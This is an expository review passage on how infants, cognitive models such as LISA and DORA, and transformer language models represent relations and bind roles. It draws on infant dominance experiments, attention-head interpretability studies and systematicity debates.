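Dominance is a better test of relations than sameness because its two roles differ. In 2011, Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed 144 infants cartoons in which a large block and a small block got in each other's way. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the larger block gave way, as if they had expected it to win. Eight-month-olds did not. The older infants may have compared the blocks, but they could also have made the prediction from the rule "big things win", which uses only one-place predicates.

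Olivier Mascaro and Gergely Csibra (2012) asked whether infants think of dominance as a property of an individual or as a relation between two. They showed infants one character prevailing over another. Fifteen-month-olds, and to a lesser extent 12-month-olds, expected the same character to prevail in a later conflict between the two. But they had no expectation about which of two characters would prevail if they had not seen them interact, even when they could have worked it out by transitive inference.

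If the infants had stored the winner as "strong", they should have expected it to beat others too. The result counts against a one-place predicate and is some of the best evidence that infants represent a relation. But infants could also have stored the two characters as a single unit, "these two, with this one winning", a conjunctive code that would not extend to other pairs either. To rule this out, an experiment would have to show that infants treat the dominant characters of two different pairs as alike, for example by teaching them something new about one winner and testing whether they expect it of the other.

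In 2017, Regina Paxton Gazes, Robert Hampton and Stella Lourenco found transitive inference in infants aged 10 to 13 months. The infants watched a hippo puppet dominate a bear and the bear dominate an elephant. When the hippo and the elephant met for the first time, the infants looked longer if the elephant won. The hippo had only won before this and the elephant had only lost, so the infants could have formed expectations from each puppet's own behavior, but Gazes and her coauthors say their control conditions rule this out.

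This result conflicts with the one from 2012, and the two experiments differ in too many ways for us to know why. If Gazes and her coauthors are right, infants could have ranked the puppets on a scale, as animals seem to do with ordered lists, without representing the relation dominates(x, y).

Mascaro and Csibra reported in 2014 that 15-month-olds found it harder to remember a circular structure, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, than a linear one. The infants also had more trouble when the order of presentation made it hard to build one structure step by step. Both findings suggest that infants combine what they see into an ordering. The findings fit a scale at least as well as relations, because a scale can't represent a loop.

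### How a relation could be learned

If infants start without relations, they need some way to acquire them. Doumas and colleagues distinguish detecting a relation from representing it as a predicate that can take new arguments. They cite evidence that six-month-olds notice differences in size and surface area, and that very young children understand when one object hides, contains, supports or hits another. But a feature that responds whenever one thing is above another doesn't specify which thing is above, so infants who detect the relation would still need to learn to represent it as a predicate.

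Their model, DORA, learns to represent relations by comparing examples:

1. DORA compares two objects, such as a truck and an elephant. Features that both objects have receive input from both, so they become about twice as active as the others.
2. It creates a new unit and connects it to the most active features. The unit becomes a one-place predicate, "big", which DORA can bind to other objects.
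3. The first version of this predicate may include irrelevant features. If the truck and the elephant are both moving, "big" will include "moving" until DORA compares further examples of big things.
4. DORA learns the two roles of a relation in the same way and binds them to objects, for example larger(truck) with smaller(car), and larger(elephant) with smaller(mouse).
5. When it compares these pairs, the truck corresponds to the elephant and the car to the mouse. DORA then links the two roles into a single predicate, larger-than.

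DORA's mistakes resemble children's. Doumas and colleagues cite Paul Quinn and colleagues' finding that infants first represent spatial relations together with the particular objects involved. They also cite a 1988 study which found that children's early relational concepts include properties of the objects. In 2022, Doumas, Guillermo Puebla, Andrea Martin and Hummel extended the model to learn relations from images. After learning to play the video game Breakout, it could play Pong without further training by mapping sideways movement in Breakout to up-and-down movement in Pong.

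DORA shows that a system can build relations from one-place predicates, but not that children do so. It also complicates Hummel and Heaton's claim that relations and mapping are independent, because its last step uses correspondences between pairs to form the relation. If children learn this way, they need some form of mapping before they have relations, and the relations-only model would describe only an animal that was born with its relations or learned them differently. The two abilities could still do separate jobs after the relations are learned, as they do in the simulations.

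### Knowledge or capacity

Older children give clearer evidence of relational thought because they can point or answer questions. When children compare two pictures of a chase, three-year-olds tend to match a chased cat to a cat in the other picture, while five-year-olds tend to match it to whoever is being chased there. Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann named this change the relational shift.

Gentner attributes the shift mainly to knowledge. Children match objects until they know enough about the relations, so the shift should come at different ages for different subjects. Around 1990, Usha Goswami and Ann Brown found evidence for this. Three-year-olds, who often fail other analogies, could complete ones based on familiar changes such as melting (chocolate is to melted chocolate as a snowman is to a melted snowman). DORA fits this account because it has to learn each relation from examples.

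Graeme Halford attributes the change to growing capacity. He measures a task's complexity by the number of arguments a person has to consider together, and estimates the age at which children can typically manage each number.

| Arguments considered together | Example | Typical age |
|---|---|---|
| One | This is a dog | 1 year |
| Two | The dog is larger than the cat | 2 years |
| Three | Ordering a dog, a cat and a mouse by combining two comparisons | 5 years |
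| Four | Judging whether 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6 | 11 years |

According to Halford, a child under five can't combine "x is larger than y" with "y is larger than z", because that involves three arguments. If he is right, infants who infer that the hippo dominates the elephant must be using something simpler, such as a scale.

If knowledge limits children's reasoning, a child should succeed with familiar relations and fail with unfamiliar ones that have the same number of arguments. If capacity is the limit, the child should fail whenever a task has too many arguments, even if the relation is familiar. Both limits could apply. The melting analogies don't rule this out, because they may involve few enough arguments for a three-year-old to handle. The LISA model of children's picture analogies, which reproduced improvement with age by raising inhibition, is closer to Halford's view.

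Hummel and Heaton's simulations can't distinguish between the accounts, because each version of LISA either represents relations or doesn't. A three-year-old who understands melting but not, say, proportions resembles the full model on one task and a model without relations on another. To simulate the child, one would have to give LISA some relations but not others, then vary how many bindings it can keep apart.

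## Testing artificial neural networks

Large language models converse, write programs and solve analogies, yet nobody designed them to have dynamic binding, multi-place predicates or structure mapping. Hummel and Heaton raise this as an objection to their own hypothesis that these abilities are minimal requirements for symbolic thought. Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that learns from very large amounts of text. If a transformer can reason with relations without these abilities, the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis survives if training has produced them inside the network, but then nobody needs to build them in.

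### A tent on a plane on a seagull

Hummel and Heaton reply that it isn't well understood how these models solve analogies, and that they might need only the statistics of their training text to do so. They accept that the way a transformer weights its inputs may resemble dynamic binding, but they deny that it is fully flexible, because the weighting depends on the training data. They expect roles to stay tied to familiar fillers, which should cause errors on unusual combinations.

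The question is whether a network represents a lion in the same way when the lion fills a role for the first time. The network's dependence on training doesn't settle this, because LISA also relies on connections that somebody set up in advance.

In 2025, Hummel and Heaton asked three models for a photorealistic image of a tent on the wing of a plane, with the plane parked on the wing of a seagull. They collected the first 12 images from each model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high tended to merge the plane with the bird. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did the same, and also reversed relations and duplicated parts.

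Merging a plane with a bird is a binding error, like that of the patient who saw a yellow pitcher as a pitcher of lemonade. The images are weaker evidence about relations, because one-place predicates are enough to work out this scene. The tent and the plane are each on top of something, and the plane and the seagull each have something on top of them. Only the tent can be on the plane, so the plane must be on the seagull. A prompt with two separate pairs, such as a tent on a plane and a canoe on a truck, would be a better test, because knowing which objects are on top and which are underneath isn't enough to tell whether the tent is on the plane or on the truck.

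The fault could also lie in the part of the system that draws. If so, the model might still answer correctly when asked in words what is on top of what.

Hummel and Heaton predict that developers will fix particular examples by training on them but that "the class of errors will persist". A newer model's success with the seagull would therefore prove little, because the prompt and the images are now public. A fair test of a 2026 model would use random objects, request each arrangement and its reverse, and compare the error rates for common and uncommon arrangements. If the model made no errors in 100 uncommon scenes, its true error rate on such scenes would probably be below 3%, and the prediction would be wrong for that model. A few striking failures would not be enough to confirm the prediction.

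### Altering a trained network

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. This could support something like binding, with the key standing for a role and the value for its filler.

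Researchers use four main methods to find out what a head does:

- **Ablation:** They set the head's output to zero and measure how much worse the network performs.
- **Patching:** They run the network on two prompts and copy some of its activity from one run into the other.
- **Blocking attention:** They prevent one token from receiving information from another.
- **Adding a vector:** They add a chosen vector to a token's vector and see whether the answer changes as expected.

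Ablation needs a control because almost any damage makes a network somewhat worse. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes zeroing the values from the top 2% of heads in each layer, ranked by how strongly they copy earlier text, and comparing this with zeroing the same number of random heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that removing its target heads, which carried information about the hidden structure of a sequence, did much more harm than removing random ones.

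### Three kinds of attention head

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B, an open language model, on the patterns that Marcus and colleagues had played to infants. Each prompt contained two examples of ABA or ABB in random tokens, followed by an incomplete third. For example, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model had to complete "ks ixe" with "ks". It was right 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, the model couldn't get the answer from familiar associations between them.

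Yang and colleagues found that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* match the third token of each example to the identical token before it. They copy mainly that token's position in the example, which amounts to labeling the third token A or B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt collect these labels from the two examples and predict the label of the missing token, here A.
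3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* use the label as a pointer. They find the token in the third example that has the label A and copy it, giving "ks".

The main evidence comes from patching. The first prompt is the one above. The second follows ABB, with "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks", and its answer is also "ks". The third token of each example is the same in both prompts, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. If the heads carried only token identity, patching their activity at these positions from the second prompt into the first would change nothing. If they carry labels, the answer should shift toward "ixe".

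Yang and colleagues measured the shift with this score:

s = (ixe − ks after patching) − (ixe − ks before patching)

Here "ixe" and "ks" are the network's raw scores for the two answers. If the scores were 6 and 10 before patching and 7 and 8 after, s would be (7 − 8) − (6 − 10) = 3.

They also compared each kind of head's output across many prompts. A head that carries labels should produce similar outputs whenever the labels match, and one that carries tokens should do so whenever the tokens match. The last two columns show how well each prediction correlated with the actual similarities.

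| Kind of head | Where they patched | What differed between the prompts | Fit to labels | Fit to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Third token of each example | Rule | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | End of the prompt | Rule | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | End of the prompt | Order of the last two tokens | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads carry some information about the tokens as well as the labels. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the heads' output doesn't depend on the tokens.

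Yang and colleagues disabled the model's 5,120 heads one after another, starting with those that scored highest for a given kind. They tested the model on 40 prompts they had not used to find the heads. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer rapidly fell to zero. When they instead disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, it took almost all of them to get the same effect.

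So the model needs all three kinds of head for this task. The ablations don't show what each kind contributes, because they all gave the same result. Hummel and Heaton could distinguish relations from mapping because each was enough to solve a task that the other could not. Here, the evidence that the three kinds of head do different things comes from patching.

### Does the rule task need relations?

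With only two possible rules, the network needs to know only whether the third token of each example matches the first or the second. The attention step compares two tokens that are both free to vary, so the network does detect sameness. But it passes on only a one-place predicate, such as "ends in a repetition", which would also have been enough for the infants. To finish the task, it has to bind labels to tokens it has never seen in those positions. These results are therefore better evidence of dynamic binding than of multi-place relations.

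The symbolic induction heads do something like mapping, because they line up the unfinished example with the finished ones. But they do this mainly by each token's position in its example, which doesn't require discovering which parts correspond.

The same three stages appeared in two tasks that depend more on relations. One used letter strings, in which a letter changes to the next or previous letter of the alphabet. The other used verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. The heads' scores on verbal analogies correlated only weakly, or negatively, with their scores on the other tasks. The networks seem to use a similar strategy in each task but with partly different heads, so they may not have one general component for relations.

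Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models in four families. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the three stages already work before a model becomes accurate. With one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%. Patching in activity from a ten-example prompt for the three kinds of heads raised accuracy to 88%. Extra examples therefore seem to strengthen an existing mechanism, so failure with few examples is weak evidence that a network lacks it.

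### Binding with tags

A network that reads "Alice friendly, Bob tall" has to keep track of who is tall. In *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2024), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models do this with binding IDs, which are vectors that act as tags. The network adds one tag to the vectors for "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it finds Bob's tag and retrieves the attribute with the same tag.

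Because the network adds the tag, "Bob" stays recognizable whichever tag it has, just as the lion does in binding by synchrony. Tags can therefore bind items, as timing does in LISA.

However, a tag only marks which things belong together, not their roles. If "lion" and "monkey" shared a tag, the network would still need another way to represent which is larger.

Later work suggests that tags are only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) identifies three signals that models use to retrieve a bound item: its position among the groups, the word paired with it, and a direct pointer to the item itself. Blocking attention along one route in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. Accuracy fell to 6% when neither the final position nor the token after the query could receive information from the query token, which names the item in question. Binding information therefore travels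 through particular tokens, but the signal based on the paired word is less abstract than a tag.

### What training has to supply

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested Hummel and Heaton's worry about familiar combinations more directly by controlling the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB, with one example in each prompt. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds.

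To test whether a network had a label independent of the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average and added the second, and did the reverse on ABB prompts. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer for the other rule.

| What they varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
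|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

In the last row, some tokens appeared only as A in training and others only as B. The networks still solved ordinary test prompts almost perfectly, although the flip rate fell as more tokens were tied to one role. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if every token had been tied to a role in training. Networks with larger vocabularies did well however many tokens had been tied to a role.

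This partly supports Hummel and Heaton. A network can solve a task without representing roles independently, and the failure appears only when familiar fillers change roles. But the claim that networks in general depend on familiar combinations is too strong, because some of these networks put tokens into roles those tokens had never filled in training.

The amount of training needed also supports Hummel and Heaton's point about efficiency. The flip rate reached 100% only with 100,000 different examples, whereas LISA needs one. The comparison favors LISA, though, because LISA starts with features that people chose for it.

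Li and Webb also varied the networks' design. Flip rates were 90% to 100% in transformers without some features that seem useful for symbols, and 100% in an MLP, which has no attention. In a second task, matching people to attributes, both kinds of network had a flip rate of 100% for binding IDs.

It is less clear how much of this is symbolic. In the two-rule task, a high flip rate shows that a network has a switch between "copy the first token" and "copy the second", and that the switch works for any token. But a symbol system also needs to combine such parts into larger structures.

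### Two readings

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks do have such structures. They fitted an equation to the vectors that networks produce:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is their tensor product. W and b rescale and shift the result. For "cats chase dogs", the fillers could be the three words, and their roles could be subject, verb and object.

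When McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's own vectors with those from the equation, its behavior hardly changed. This held for small networks and for seven language models. They also used the equation to edit what a network represents. After a network read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject adjective role to the object adjective role, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

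The sum is closer to a multi-place relation than a tag is, because it holds several roles at once. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This shows that the network combines roles and fillers in a regular way, but not that it can handle combinations missing from its own training, since its training text presumably included many scientists as subjects. Li and Webb tested that by reversing roles, but only in small networks.

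Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, distinguish behaving systematically from explaining why a mind must be systematic. Suppose a language has only four sentences, meaning aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stores the four as a list handles all of them, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four. A system that builds sentences from a, b and R has to represent all four unless someone adds a restriction.

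In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words stand for colored discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". They presented the model, which has become prominent, as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that it struggled with rules slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. This is good evidence against the model, but it doesn't show that much larger language models fail in the same way.

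Li and Webb's results support both sides of the debate over what explains systematicity. Some of their networks could use a token as A but not as B, a limitation that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no person has, so a transformer's design doesn't guarantee systematicity. But networks trained on varied data became systematic, which suggests that people are systematic because most of them meet the same words and objects in many roles. A symbolic design doesn't strictly guarantee systematicity either, since Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that one can add a rule allowing a, but not b, to come first.

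Scores on abstract puzzles show whether networks can solve them, but not how. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3, one of the models in the seagull test, scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Such networks can very probably infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples. But the score is compatible with both readings, and the analyses of attention heads come from older open models.

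### Designed parts and learned parts

Hummel and Heaton knew which function they were removing when they set LISA's mapping rate to zero. Yang and colleagues first had to find the relevant parts of the network by scoring every attention head on the rule task. A name like "symbol abstraction head" therefore describes what a head does in the tasks they tested, and the same head may do other things elsewhere.

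A learned ability may also be spread over many parts. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. In one small model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a measure of learning from the prompt by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16, a larger effect that testing only the head would have missed.

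Disabling a head also gives later layers input unlike any they received in training, so some of the harm may come from this disruption. Disabling random heads as a control and patching in activity from real prompts reduce this problem. LISA has a different problem, since Hummel and Heaton had to rewrite its facts to remove relations.

The most important factor is whether a mechanism is removed before or after training. Disabling a few kinds of attention head in a trained language model destroys its performance on the rule task, which shows that the trained model relies on them. Yet Li and Webb's MLP learned a version of the task without any attention, so a network can learn another way to do it. LISA's four versions did not learn their relations or features, so they had no chance to find another way, and their failures can't show what a learning system would need.

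To match the 17 simulations more closely, researchers could train networks from scratch on many versions of the stacking and coffee-maker tasks, with the single-object features made misleading. They could then search the successful networks for a part that joins two roles, and disable it. If Hummel and Heaton are right, disabling it should ruin the network's stacking but not its ability to judge whether a cat can walk on a table.
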